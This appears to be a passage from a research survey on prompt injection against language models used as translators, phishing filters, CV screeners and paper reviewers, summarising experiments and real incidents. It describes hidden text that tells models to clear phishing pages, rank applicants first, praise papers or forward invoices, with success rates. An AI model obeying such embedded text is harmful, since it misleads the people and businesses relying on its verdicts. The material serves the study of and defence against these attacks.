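None of the reports on Google Translate shows an attack of this kind. The tester thought a web page mistranslated for every visitor would be more serious than the question-answering, but did not test web pages, documents or the interface that Google sells to other companies.

### Tests on 817 questions

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) had measured the same weakness two years earlier in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*. They took 817 English questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether language models answer truthfully. They translated the questions into German, French, Romanian and Russian with a fixed-function translator, chosen because it has no tendency to answer questions, and removed the bad translations. For the attack, they put a sentence before each question telling the model to answer it rather than translate it.

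They tested six families of models, which are now old: T5 and FLAN-T5 from Google, GPT-3 and InstructGPT from OpenAI, and Llama 2 and its chat version from Meta. The models ranged from 61 million to 175 billion parameters. Every correct translation of a question ends with a question mark, so they reported the share of outputs that ended with one as accuracy. The averages across models were as follows.

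| Direction | Accuracy on ordinary questions | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 90.4% | 62.9% |
| French to English | 92.6% | 73.4% |
| Romanian to English | 90.8% | 66.3% |
| Russian to English | 90.3% | 75.6% |
| English to German | 73.1% | 48.6% |
| English to French | 73.9% | 54.5% |
| English to Romanian | 74.6% | 55.0% |
| English to Russian | 70.8% | 50.5% |

Sun and Miceli-Barone concluded that models are more likely to answer a question when it is in English, probably because English dominates their training data. The table supports a narrower claim, because accuracy was lower for English questions even without an attack, and the attack lowered accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average in both directions. The two halves of the table also cover different models, since the researchers tested T5 and FLAN-T5 only on translation from English.

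The question mark is a crude measure that can err in either direction. Some T5 models returned blank space, which counted as a failure even though they had not obeyed the attack. Without an example translation in the prompt, Llama 2 often repeated the English question, which counted as a success even though it had translated nothing. An accuracy of 50% therefore does not mean that the attack succeeded half the time.

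### Why larger models sometimes did worse

Larger models usually translate better, but in some model families they were more vulnerable to the attack. When GPT-3 and InstructGPT translated from English into German or French, accuracy under attack peaked at the middle sizes and fell sharply at the largest. Llama 2 also got worse with size when translating into English if the prompt contained no example translation.

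A small model may keep translating because it doesn't understand the added request well enough to obey it, the same reason as in the Inverse Scaling Prize task on repeating sentences.

Larger models did not always do worse, though. Two later OpenAI models, as large as the biggest GPT-3, reversed the decline. With one example translation in the prompt, Llama 2 no longer got steadily worse with size. The chat version of Llama 2 got worse and then better as it grew, while T5 and FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend. Without an example, Llama 2 also lost accuracy with size on ordinary questions, so the attack cannot explain all of its decline. The study gives developers a reason to test a bigger model again before installing it, but not to prefer a small one.

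### A wrong answer with a better score

Sun and Miceli-Barone needed the question-mark measure because BLEU, the usual score for translation quality, could miss the failure. In their example, the reference translation is "What are some movies still banned in Australia for being offensive?" A good translation used "films" for "movies" and "for offensiveness" for "for being offensive", and scored 23. Another output, which answered the question by saying that no movies are banned in Australia for being offensive, scored 39.

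BLEU takes the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words:

BLEU = 100 × length factor × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of matching single words, p₂ the share of matching pairs, and so on. The length factor lowers the score of an output shorter than the reference. If punctuation marks count as words, the example works out like this:

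| | Single words | Pairs | Threes | Fours | Length factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good translation | 9 of 11 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 8 | 0.91 | 44 |
| Answer to the question | 8 of 10 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 7 | 0.82 | 45 |

The answer scores well because it repeats six words of the reference in a row, while the good translation loses matches each time it uses a synonym. This calculation gives a much smaller gap than the one between the published scores of 23 and 39, probably because Sun and Miceli-Barone used different settings. But even a tie is a bad result, because the measure is supposed to distinguish good translations from wrong ones.

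A company that checks a new translation model only by its average BLEU score could therefore approve one that sometimes answers questions instead of translating them. BLEU also needs a reference translation, which users' text doesn't come with. Sun and Miceli-Barone's measure is crude, but it catches this failure because it checks for something every correct output must have.

### General models against specialized translators

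A larger comparison followed the same year. Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, ran their attacks on the systems in the 2024 translation contest of WMT, a machine translation conference. They divided the systems into four groups:

- Nine general models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B, each with four example translations in the prompt.
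- Eleven language models that their developers had fine-tuned for translation.
- Sixteen other systems, including encoder-decoder translators of the older type and some whose design the researchers did not know.
- Four commercial online services, which the contest kept anonymous.

A small version of GPT-4o sorted the outputs into translations, answers and everything else. The direct attack was close to the one in the earlier study.

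| Type of system | Answers, ordinary questions | Answers, direct attack | Translations, ordinary questions | Translations, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General models | 6% | 46% | 92% | 48% |
| Fine-tuned for translation | 6% | 26% | 93% | 65% |
| Other architectures | 6% | 22% | 62% | 40% |
| Online services | 7% | 14% | 91% | 76% |

The models fine-tuned for translation answered little more than half as often as the general ones, and they translated ordinary questions slightly better. This is a strong argument for a specialized model if a company needs only a translator. Fine-tuning may not account for the whole difference, however, because the two groups started from different models. The fine-tuned models also still answered 26% of the time, which is far too often for a product that handles strangers' text.

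Other architectures produced answers in only 22% of their outputs under attack, but only 40% were translations and the remaining 38% were neither. Even without an attack, these systems translated just 62% of ordinary questions. A garbled translation gives the attacker no new function, but it is also useless to the customer. The group average also mixes weak experimental systems with good ones, so it is a poor guide to how a well-made older translator, such as Google's Classic mode, would perform.

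An older translator cannot take on another task, so some of this group's answers may have come from systems of unknown design that used language models. The judging model probably also made mistakes, which could account for some of the 6% of ordinary questions that it marked as answered.

The online services did best against the direct attack, but their lead depended on how the attack was written. Two other attacks made the source text look like a finished translation followed by a new task. In the simpler one, the services' share of answers rose to 32%, about the same as for the fine-tuned models (31%) and not far below the general ones (39%). When the researchers put the same attack into JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, the services' share dropped to 6%. Since the contest did not name the services or describe their models, the services' results cannot show whether a language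 model or a fixed-function one was safer.

The effect of the attack's language varied between types of system. For Czech to Ukrainian and Japanese to Chinese, Miceli-Barone and Sun compared English attacks with attacks in the source language. When the direct attack was in English, the online services answered 17 percentage points more often, while the general models answered 23 points less often. These results count against a simple rule that English requests are the most dangerous, even though only English ones worked in the LessWrong test of Google Translate.

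Systems that translated ordinary questions better were slightly harder to attack, but translation quality explained only about 14% of the variation between systems. In this experiment, the attack lowered the general models' BLEU score from 43.7 to 17.5 because every sentence in the attacked set contained an injection. In a live service, where perhaps one text in many thousands contains one, the average score would barely change.

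These figures describe systems from 2024, and comparable measurements of current services are hard to find. The contest also limited attacks to a single line of text, which excluded the kind of input that worked on Google Translate in February 2026. A translator that passed every test might still have been vulnerable to that input.

### Keeping the older model available

Companies can offer customers more than one kind of translation model. Google Cloud's *Choose the right Cloud Translation* lists a neural translation model as the default for business customers and a large language model as an alternative. DeepL, a German translation company, lets paying customers switch between a classic model and a newer language model for some language pairs. Its help page presents the choice as one of translation quality.

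Security can also affect the choice of model. A business that translates its own brochures controls the source text and can use whichever model writes better. A business that translates complaints from the public has more reason to use the classic model, at least when the translation goes straight into other software without anyone reading it first. This choice exists only while the supplier keeps both models running.

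### Translators that take requests on purpose

Translation products are starting to accept the kind of instructions that an injection imitates. On February 26, 2026, less than three weeks after the press reports, Google added explanations, alternative wordings and follow-up requests to its Translate app. Slator's *Google Updates Translate with AI-Powered Context and Interactive Features* (2026) describes this as a move towards an assistant, and notes that OpenAI had launched a similar product, ChatGPT Translate, earlier in the year. A plain translator can treat everything the user enters as text to translate. Once users can legitimately ask for a more formal translation, the developer has to keep their requests separate from that text.

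Even the choice of target language can become an instruction to the model. The search company Kagi built its translator on language models from its launch in November 2024, so it did not migrate from narrower software. In March 2026 it added a joke language that turns plain statements into boastful LinkedIn posts. WinBuzzer's *Kagi Translate Goes Viral with “LinkedIn Speak” As Output Language* (2026) reports that users then found they could enter any text as the target language, and soon asked for translations into "angry pirate". One commenter noted that the model seemed to have no content filter.

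Kagi appears to allow this deliberately, and the user who enters a strange language sees the result. A company that wanted to prevent it could check the target language against a list before building the prompt. It couldn't do the same for the source text, because a translator has to accept whatever people write.

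## Spam and phishing filters

The main reason to put an instruction-following model in a phishing filter is that it can recognize an attack without having seen examples of it. Older detectors, which rely on fixed sets of brands and logos, often miss such attacks. According to Koide and colleagues, these detectors also perform poorly on text in several languages and on tricks whose meaning depends on context.

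Koide's team tested four models (GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 27B) on 25 phishing pages that a website-scanning service had recorded on a single day. The models identified every page, even when the prompt did little more than ask whether the site was phishing. The pages all imitated well-known brands, and the team wanted pages that the models could already identify, so the models would probably miss some harder ones.

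*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 2,000 emails, half of them phishing. Without any training on that collection, GPT-4o classified 95% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4 94% and Grok-3 88%. The small classifiers that Ahmed and Pourmoafi trained for the task did better on their own test emails, at about 99%. A company with plenty of labelled mail may therefore gain little on familiar phishing by moving to a general-purpose model, but it should gain on phishing that its labelled mail doesn't resemble.

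Language models can also classify emails in languages for which a company has no labelled examples, but they make more mistakes in those languages. Hasan and colleagues translated a set of emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi and measured how many legitimate emails each model flagged.

| Model | False positive rate, English | False positive rate, average of the three other languages |
|---|---|---|
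| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 43.3% |

The test included only nine phishing emails per language, too few to measure how much phishing the models caught. Even in English, false alarms can make up a large share of flagged messages when most mail is legitimate. In a set of 180 legitimate emails and 20 phishing ones, between 16% and 66% of the messages the models flagged were legitimate, depending on the model and the prompt.

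### The sender writes the evidence

Someone who builds a phishing page controls its address, code and images, which is everything the filter examines. The page still has to fool visitors, so the attacker can't fill it with strange visible messages to the filter. The attacker can instead put those messages in hidden text, which the filter reads but visitors don't see.

An attacker may be able to make an automated phishing filter fail even if the model correctly recognizes the page as phishing. Koide and colleagues describe attacks that try to do this by making the model refuse to answer, reply in a format that the next program cannot read, or produce so much text that it runs out of tokens. In several of their tests, the model's explanation mentioned signs of phishing, but the part of the answer that the software needed was corrupted.

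To measure the weakness, they imitated the login pages of 10 heavily impersonated brands. They wrote 25 messages aimed at the model and put each in eight different places on each page, which gave 10 × 25 × 8 = 2,000 pages. The model received the page's code, a screenshot and the address. The researchers defined the attack success rate as

attack success rate = pages without a valid "phishing" verdict / all pages

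They compared a minimal prompt, a detailed prompt based on their earlier phishing detector, and a defence of their own called InjectDefuser.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% |

Without the added messages, every model identified all ten base pages in five trials under each prompt, so the messages almost certainly caused the failures. The pages were also easy to identify, because their addresses were random letters, which no real bank or shop would use, and the models had already learned the brands' proper addresses.

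Counting refusals and unreadable answers as successful attacks makes sense for a filter that lets a page through whenever it gets no verdict. But the overall rates combine wrong verdicts with missing ones, so they overstate the danger to a filter that blocks or holds any page without a valid verdict.

The most effective messages claimed that the page had an innocent purpose, such as teaching people about security, rather than relying on orders to the model. With the minimal prompt, such claims succeeded 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok 4 Fast. A design like ASIDE, which only separates instructions from data, would not stop these claims from misleading a model.

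Attacks generally worked better with text that visitors never see than with text shown on the page. Attacks that used faint or tiny visible text worked better on models that were better at reading images. Better image reading should help a filter notice a copied logo, but it also lets the filter read messages that people overlook.

Some attacks worked even when the attacker could change only the page's address. Across 200 such tests, GPT-5 failed 20% of the time with the minimal prompt, 1% with the detailed one and never with InjectDefuser. Grok 4 Fast failed 33.5% of the time with the minimal prompt, 2% with the detailed one and 8% with InjectDefuser. Gemma never failed.

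Models also failed when given a smaller task. Some research systems ask a language model only whether a page requests login details, then pass the answer to other software. On 40 pages with faint added text, Llama 4 failed at this task 25% of the time and GPT-5 failed 20% of the time.

### InjectDefuser on real pages

InjectDefuser has three parts. The prompt marks the start and end of the page's content with an identifier that the attacker can't predict, and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside. The system can also look up the brand's legitimate addresses and add them to the prompt, so the model doesn't have to rely on memory. Finally, ordinary software checks that the answer has the required format, repairs small errors and treats large ones as a possible sign of an attack.

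With this defence, GPT-5 failed on only 5 of the 2,000 pages, but it did worse on real phishing pages. The researchers added messages to the 25 real pages described above, using three kinds of attack, each in three places, for a total of 225 tests per model and prompt.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.0% | 20.9% | 8.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70.2% | 43.6% | 25.8% |
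| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 62.2% | 48.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.1% | 45.3% | 20.4% |

The two experiments used different mixes of attacks, so real pages alone do not explain the change from 0.3% to 8.9%. The 8.9% figure is still the more sensible one for someone deciding whether to install the system, but it may be optimistic because the researchers did not test attackers who study the defence and adapt to it.

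### False alarms in a batch of 110,000 pages

Koide and colleagues also tested 250 ordinary websites from near the bottom of a list of the million most popular, because a filter could resist every attack by labeling every page as phishing. InjectDefuser wrongly flagged 1.2% of them with GPT-5, 4.4% with Grok 4 Fast and 3.6% with Llama 4. With Gemma, it wrongly flagged 25.2%, compared with 6.5% under the minimal prompt.

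Suppose a company checks 10,000 phishing pages that contain attacks and 100,000 harmless pages. If the rates from the 2,000-page test and the test of ordinary websites both hold, the results would be as follows.

| Model and prompt | Attacked pages missed | Harmless pages flagged | Share of flagged pages that are phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 3,990 | 1,600 | 79% |
| GPT-5, detailed | 1,010 | 800 | 92% |
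| GPT-5, InjectDefuser | 25 | 1,200 | 89% |
| Gemma 3, minimal | 6,470 | 6,500 | 35% |
| Gemma 3, detailed | 5,540 | 7,600 | 37% |
| Gemma 3, InjectDefuser | 3,670 | 25,200 | 20% |

For GPT-5, the defence seems worthwhile. It catches 985 more phishing pages than the detailed prompt and wrongly flags 400 more harmless ones, though the figure of 400 comes from a difference of one website in the sample of 250. For Gemma, the defence catches 2,800 more phishing pages than the minimal prompt but wrongly flags 18,700 more harmless ones, or nearly seven for every extra phishing page caught.

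The example also assumes that one page in eleven contains an attack, which is far too high for current conditions. When Koide and colleagues searched real phishing sites for messages to language models, they found no clear cases. If the batch contained 100 attacked pages instead of 10,000, the defence would help Gemma catch about 28 more of them but would still make it flag 18,700 more harmless pages. A company using a small model like this would do better to change the model than to add the defence.

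InjectDefuser adds little cost. With GPT-5, it added at least 573 tokens per page, or about $0.00072, which comes to $79 for the whole batch. The delay is a bigger problem, since checking a page took 14.65 seconds on average, including 3.08 seconds for the defence's own processing. Nobody will notice if an email arrives 15 seconds late, but a person who has just clicked a link will not want to wait that long for the page to open.

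### Lower rates in a test on emails

Hasan and colleagues also tested injections and found far lower attack success rates. When they added a single instruction to 1,000 phishing emails, Grok-3 labelled 12.3% of the emails safe, compared with 4.2% for GPT-4o and 1.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Part of the gap comes from different definitions of success. Hasan and colleagues excluded answers when they could not extract a clear verdict, while Koide and colleagues counted such answers as successes. The emails, web pages, models and messages also differed.

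It isn't clear that the instruction had any effect. The researchers did not subtract the phishing emails that the models would have missed without it, and the models had misclassified 12%, 5% and 6% of the original collection of phishing and legitimate mail. Those figures combine missed phishing with legitimate mail flagged as phishing, so they can't show whether the instruction worked, but they are close enough to the "attack" results for Grok-3 and GPT-4o to cast doubt on those results.

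A second experiment suggests that an injection can backfire. Hasan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite phishing emails in polished business language. Of the 189 usable results, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 12.7%, GPT-4o missed 4.2% and Grok-3 missed none, though Grok-3's score is less impressive because it flagged so much legitimate mail elsewhere. When the researchers added six different injections to the same rewritten emails, the miss rate fell to 2.9% for Claude and 1.1% for GPT-4o, but rose to 1.6% for Grok-3. The injected text may have given the emails away to Claude and GPT-4o, since a legitimate sender has no reason to tell a filter what to decide.

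### What the developer's prompt can do

The wording of the developer's prompt can matter more than anything an attacker adds. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) ran 220,000 tests in which 11 models, given 10 different prompts, acted as an email assistant and decided whether to go ahead with the links in a message. The phishing emails were written to fool people and contained no text addressed to the model. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of them when its prompt prioritized security and 97% when it prioritized efficiency.

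Litvak then looked for better prompts. The most useful clue was whether the sender's address and the link belonged to the same domain, and a prompt built around such clues caught 93.7% of phishing with a false positive rate of 3.8%. However, the two domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate test emails. They match less often in real mail, since people often send links to shared documents or meetings hosted by another company.

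An attacker can also satisfy the rule by registering one domain and using it for both the address and the link. On 73 such emails, the prompts based on domain matching lost up to half of their ability to catch phishing. Litvak examined the models' explanations for their wrong answers and found that 98% were consistent with treating the match as a sign of safety. The models had followed the developer's instructions correctly, but the instructions were flawed because a match doesn't prove that an email is safe.

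Lowd and Meek's more accurate spam filter had a similar fault twenty years earlier, because it relied heavily on a few words that a spammer could add. A prompt can introduce the same fault into a model. Some models that did well with general safety instructions detected up to 19 percentage points less phishing when told to concentrate on particular clues. Prompts are easy to rewrite, so someone can easily introduce a weakness without noticing.

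### Attempts in real mail, 2025

Phishers have started to write for language models as well as people. In July 2025, *Threat Spotlight*, from the email security company Barracuda, reported malicious prompts hidden in ordinary-looking emails to users of AI assistants. A case in August was aimed more directly at filters. Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* describes a fake notice about an expiring password, analysed by a researcher called Anurag, that also contained hidden text for automated systems.

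According to *promptbait* (2025), a blog post on the case, the text was meant to send the model into long chains of reasoning so that it would not label the message as phishing. This resembles the attacks in Koide's study that try to exhaust the filter. Apostol (2025), in *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, more cautiously called the technique a possible injection.

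SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice sent on September 6, 2025, and found by the security company StrongestLayer. The email's hidden text addressed its reader as a language model and asked it to judge the email harmless, which is hard to explain unless the attacker expected a language model to scan it. The hidden text also included irrelevant remarks in several languages, probably to confuse language-detection software. The attachment tried to exploit a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2022.

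### Attempts in real mail, 2026

The most common form of prompt injection in email is unrelated text hidden in the message, according to a May 2026 account by Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime Security, another email security company. One message was a standard scam about renewing cloud storage, with the small print of a real Adidas newsletter hidden inside. Another was a fake health-insurance announcement that hid a passage from an online romance novel. Neither hidden text mentioned filters or asked for anything. The attackers apparently hoped that the email would look more like a newsletter that people had signed up for. Sublime's software flagged both messages. Bertiger and Wescott said that injections with an explicit command, the kind that makes headlines, made up less than 1% of what they saw.

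Sublime reported a more elaborate case in June in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026). A phishing email contained a fake shared document, followed by text that looked like information about the user's open browser tabs. Scholten and Filar interpret this as an attempt to make an AI scanner treat the text as its own thoughts and overlook the phishing link. Sublime's software flagged this message too.

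The phisher may instead have used Microsoft's Copilot assistant to write the email and accidentally copied some of the assistant's input into it. *Copilot and metadata* (2026), a question that a user called Owner Accounts posted on Microsoft's support forum a few weeks before Sublime's report, contains a nearly identical block of text. A forum moderator explained that Microsoft's Edge browser sends this text to Copilot along with the user's request. An accident would also explain why the text ends with a statement about ignoring embedded instructions, which is a sensible precaution for an assistant but an odd thing for an attacker to include. This explanation is a guess, since the forum discussion does not mention the phishing email, but so is Scholten and Filar's account of the motive.

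By October, some attackers had shifted from targeting filters to targeting the assistants that people use to manage their mail. Sublime Security's *Attack spotlight* lists a report from October 26 on an invoice fraud campaign of this kind. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that the messages asked for about $88,000 and contained a hidden instruction to forward the invoice to an address that appeared to belong to the victim's accounts department. When Sublime tested several models on the message, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some recognized the attack and recommended reporting it.

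*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another October case, in which Barracuda found an email with hidden instructions for the software that summarizes a user's inbox. The sender's reputation, rather than the hidden instructions, helped the email get past filters, as it came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

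### Microsoft's search for hidden prompts

Counting these attacks is difficult, as Microsoft researchers found when they built a signature (a pattern that software searches for) to catch hidden prompts in email. It looked for a little-used group of invisible characters that had become well known after security researchers hid instructions in them. The first version kept matching harmless emails that contained the flag emoji for England, Scotland or Wales, which use the same characters. After the researchers excluded those emoji, most of the remaining matches came from email-security systems, mailbox providers and people testing the technique.

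On February 8, 2026, the signature matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million, and the daily count later reached 2.37 million. The messages nearly stopped at weekends, and the high volumes lasted until mid-May.

The researchers examined a sample of the messages and found no instructions to an AI system. The senders were offering business loans and had put invisible characters inside words such as "funding" so that a filter searching for the word would not find it. About 96% of the signature's matches came from this one pattern of finance-themed senders, so the graph alone could be mistaken for evidence of a surge in prompt injection.

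Inserting characters that split a suspicious word stops a word-weighting filter from counting that word as a sign of spam, just as rewriting the message would. The trick could also affect a language model, because a tokenizer may cut the altered word into unfamiliar pieces. Microsoft's software can counter it by taking an image of the message and reading the text a person would see. Other layers of the company's protection, such as checks on the sender's reputation, flagged over 99% of the altered messages without having to detect the inserted characters.

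The trick may even have made the messages easier to catch. Legitimate email rarely contains these characters except in the three flags, so finding them elsewhere is strong evidence that something is wrong.

### Is hidden harmless text prompt injection?

Security companies disagree about what to call the use of newsletters and romance novels in phishing emails. Bertiger and Wescott describe it as indirect prompt injection, while Barracuda calls it text salting. Underhill (2026), in *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting*, reports that Barracuda had found over a million retail-themed phishing emails using the tactic since April, and describes it as an old spam technique that attackers are now using against AI filters.

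Barracuda's name fits better because a newsletter about running shoes contains no instruction for the filter to follow. The newsletter is a better-disguised version of the padding that spammers used against word-counting filters. If padding worked against a filter before it migrated and still works afterwards, that is not a security regression.

The false claims in Koide's experiment, such as a statement that a page exists for security training, work because the model understands them. A word-weighting filter would have added up the weights of "security" and "training" without interpreting the statement. The weakness is therefore new, although "prompt injection" is not quite the right name for it because the claims are not instructions.

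This distinction affects which defences are worth using. Telling a model to ignore instructions in an email does nothing about a hidden newsletter, which contains no instructions. Removing text that the recipient can't see would deal with both the newsletter and hidden commands, but not with a visible false claim, such as a rarely read line at the bottom of a page. To catch that, the filter needs outside evidence, such as the list of legitimate addresses in InjectDefuser.

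### Whether any attempt has worked

None of these reports shows that text aimed at a language model got a phishing email past a working filter. Wescott said of the hidden newsletters and stories, "We did not see it work," though he told IT Brew he could imagine a case in which it would. He had seen a few dozen different examples in the week of the interview. SC Media's report on the Booking.com email describes prompt injections used to bypass scanners but does not name a scanner that was fooled.

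Claims of success are easier to find for text salting. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) describes the tactic as effective against both traditional and AI-powered products. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of incidents, makes a stronger claim in its title. But the million emails are those Barracuda identified, and the accounts of its research give no figure for how many reached an inbox, so the total is not evidence of a high success rate.

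Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026) reported only a handful of confirmed prompt injection victims across all kinds of products as of May. The true number could be higher, because security companies mostly write about attacks their own software caught, and an email that used hidden text to get past a filter would look like any other phishing message that got through. To find out whether the hidden text was responsible, the filter's owner would have to run the same email again without it. Neither Sublime nor Barracuda appears to have published such a test on real mail.

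## Screening of CVs, advertisements, code and court filings

Older screening software compared each document with material the software's owner had prepared. A keyword matcher searched each CV for the skills named in a job advertisement. Advertising platforms kept lists of banned words, products and web addresses. Malware scanners searched files for signatures taken from harmful software that analysts had already examined, and some also monitored what programs did when they ran.

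In its simplest form, a keyword matcher calculates

score = required terms found in the CV / required terms in the job advertisement

If the advertisement names ten skills and the CV contains seven, the score is 70%. An applicant who adds the other three, truthfully or not, gets 100%. Adding a sentence that tells the software to recommend the applicant leaves the score at 70%, because the sentence names none of the missing skills.

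An instruction-following model receives the job description and the whole CV and returns a judgment, such as a ranking with reasons. It can recognize relevant experience described in unexpected words. It can also interpret a request for a recommendation written in the CV, so applicants can now address the model that evaluates them. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* describes the same arrangement in code scanning, with the suspect file in place of the CV.

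Some of these products replaced an older automatic tool, but others took over work that people had done. In those cases the weakness is new, but it isn't strictly a security regression because there was no earlier version of the product.

| Documents | Who or what screened them before | Possible regression? |
|---|---|---|
| CVs | Keyword matchers, then recruiters | Yes |
| Advertisements | Automatic rules, with human reviewers | Yes |
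| Code | Signature and behaviour scanners | Yes, if the model replaces them instead of working beside them |
| Research papers | Other scientists | No |
| Court filings | Judges and clerks | No |

### Instructions hidden in CVs

In 2025 Louis Taylor, a recruiter in Britain, turned all the text in an engineer's CV black and found a hidden line at the bottom telling ChatGPT to call the applicant exceptionally well qualified. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint from The New York Times, reports that the applicant got the idea from TikTok and did not get the job.

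Other applicants told the newspaper that the trick had worked. A recent graduate got one interview from about 60 applications, then six from about 30 after adding hidden prompts, and one of the later applications led to a job. Luck alone would rarely produce such a difference for one person, but many people had tried the trick, so a reporter looking for successes would probably find some by chance. A consultant in London received five interview invitations within days of adding similar text, but at least one recruiter rejected him after discovering it.

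Recruiters quoted in Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* say that hidden text does not influence hiring software, but they are poorly placed to know because they see only the attempts that somebody noticed. Greenhouse, a hiring platform, estimated that 1% of CVs in the first half of 2025 contained hidden text. The staffing company ManpowerGroup reported about 10%, but only among CVs scanned with its new AI system. The company's Max Leaming told The Independent that the share of all its CVs was probably in single digits.

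### One added sentence among ten CVs

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured how adding one sentence to a CV changed its ranking. They asked two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the older GPT-4o-mini, to rank ten invented CVs for an IT support job, then to rank them again with the sentence added to one CV. The sentence either claimed that the candidate was exceptional or instructed the model to rank the candidate above everyone else. Neither version mentioned a skill or qualification, so a keyword matcher would have given it no credit.

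In one pool, all ten candidates had five years of experience, the minimum for the job. In the other, five candidates had five years and five had ten. The table gives the average number of places gained. The "most possible" column assumes that the model initially ranked the more experienced candidates in the top five places.

| CV with the added sentence | Most possible | DeepSeek, claim | DeepSeek, instruction | GPT-4o-mini, claim | GPT-4o-mini, instruction |
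|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| More experienced, mixed pool | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Less experienced, mixed pool | 7.0 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

On DeepSeek, the instruction moved a less experienced candidate from about eighth place to first or second on average. Baxi and colleagues write that weaker candidates can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones, which understates this result. The claim usually didn't affect GPT-4o-mini's rankings but the instruction often did, so a model that resists one kind of sentence may not resist the other.

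The advantage shrinks as more applicants use the trick, partly for arithmetical reasons. Suppose that k of ten equal candidates add the sentence and it always works. They then share the top k places, whose average rank is (k + 1) / 2. The average rank before was 5.5, so

average gain = 5.5 − (k + 1) / 2 = 5 − k / 2

If one of ten candidates adds the sentence to their CV, that candidate gains 4.5 places on average. If five add it, each gains 2.5, and if all ten do, nobody gains. In the experiment, gains on DeepSeek also fell steadily as more CVs carried the sentence, and hardly any of the altered CVs rose once eight or more of the ten had it. The smaller gains don't mean that the model had become harder to fool. In the example with five users, the five honest candidates drop from an average rank of 5.5 to 8.

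The experiment covered one job, and the invented CVs differed only in details related to experience. Real CVs give a model much more to weigh, so one sentence could matter less. The experiment also ended with the ranking, before any recruiter read the CVs.

### Papers written for a machine reviewer

Scientific journals and conferences ask other scientists to review papers before accepting them, and some reviewers now have a language model do it. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported hidden instructions in 17 papers posted online before publication. *Hidden AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Papers Only Positive Comments* (Crouse, 2025) puts their authors at 14 institutions in eight countries. The journal Nature then found 18 such papers, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in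 Their Papers*.

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, sorts 18 papers by the instructions hidden in them. Ten had instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both, while the other three had detailed instructions on what to praise. iAfrica reports that a professor at Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI where conferences forbid it. That defence would be stronger if the instructions had been written to expose those reviewers rather than to obtain praise from their software.

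Early tests of whether such text works seemed to disagree. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested the wording from the real cases on two papers and found no clear benefit, but the model had already rated them 8 and 8.3 without it. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) reported acceptance rates of up to 100% with simple injections, but many of the models it tested favoured acceptance more than 95% of the time anyway. When models already rate papers this favourably, there is little room to measure an injection's effect.

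*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by looking at papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10. Twelve models reviewed 898 papers from three machine-learning conferences, with and without a hidden instruction. The results for five of the models, averaged over the three conferences, are below.

| Model | Papers below 8 without the instruction | Of these, share whose score rose | Of these, share that reached 8 |
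|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 67.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29% | 73.9% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30% | 76.6% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 10.3% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 9.5% | 1.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released in May 2026, was the newest model in the test and among the easiest to sway, so buyers cannot assume that a recent model is resistant. Some of the small score increases for Claude and GPT-5.4 may be ordinary variation, because commercial models can score the same paper differently on different days.

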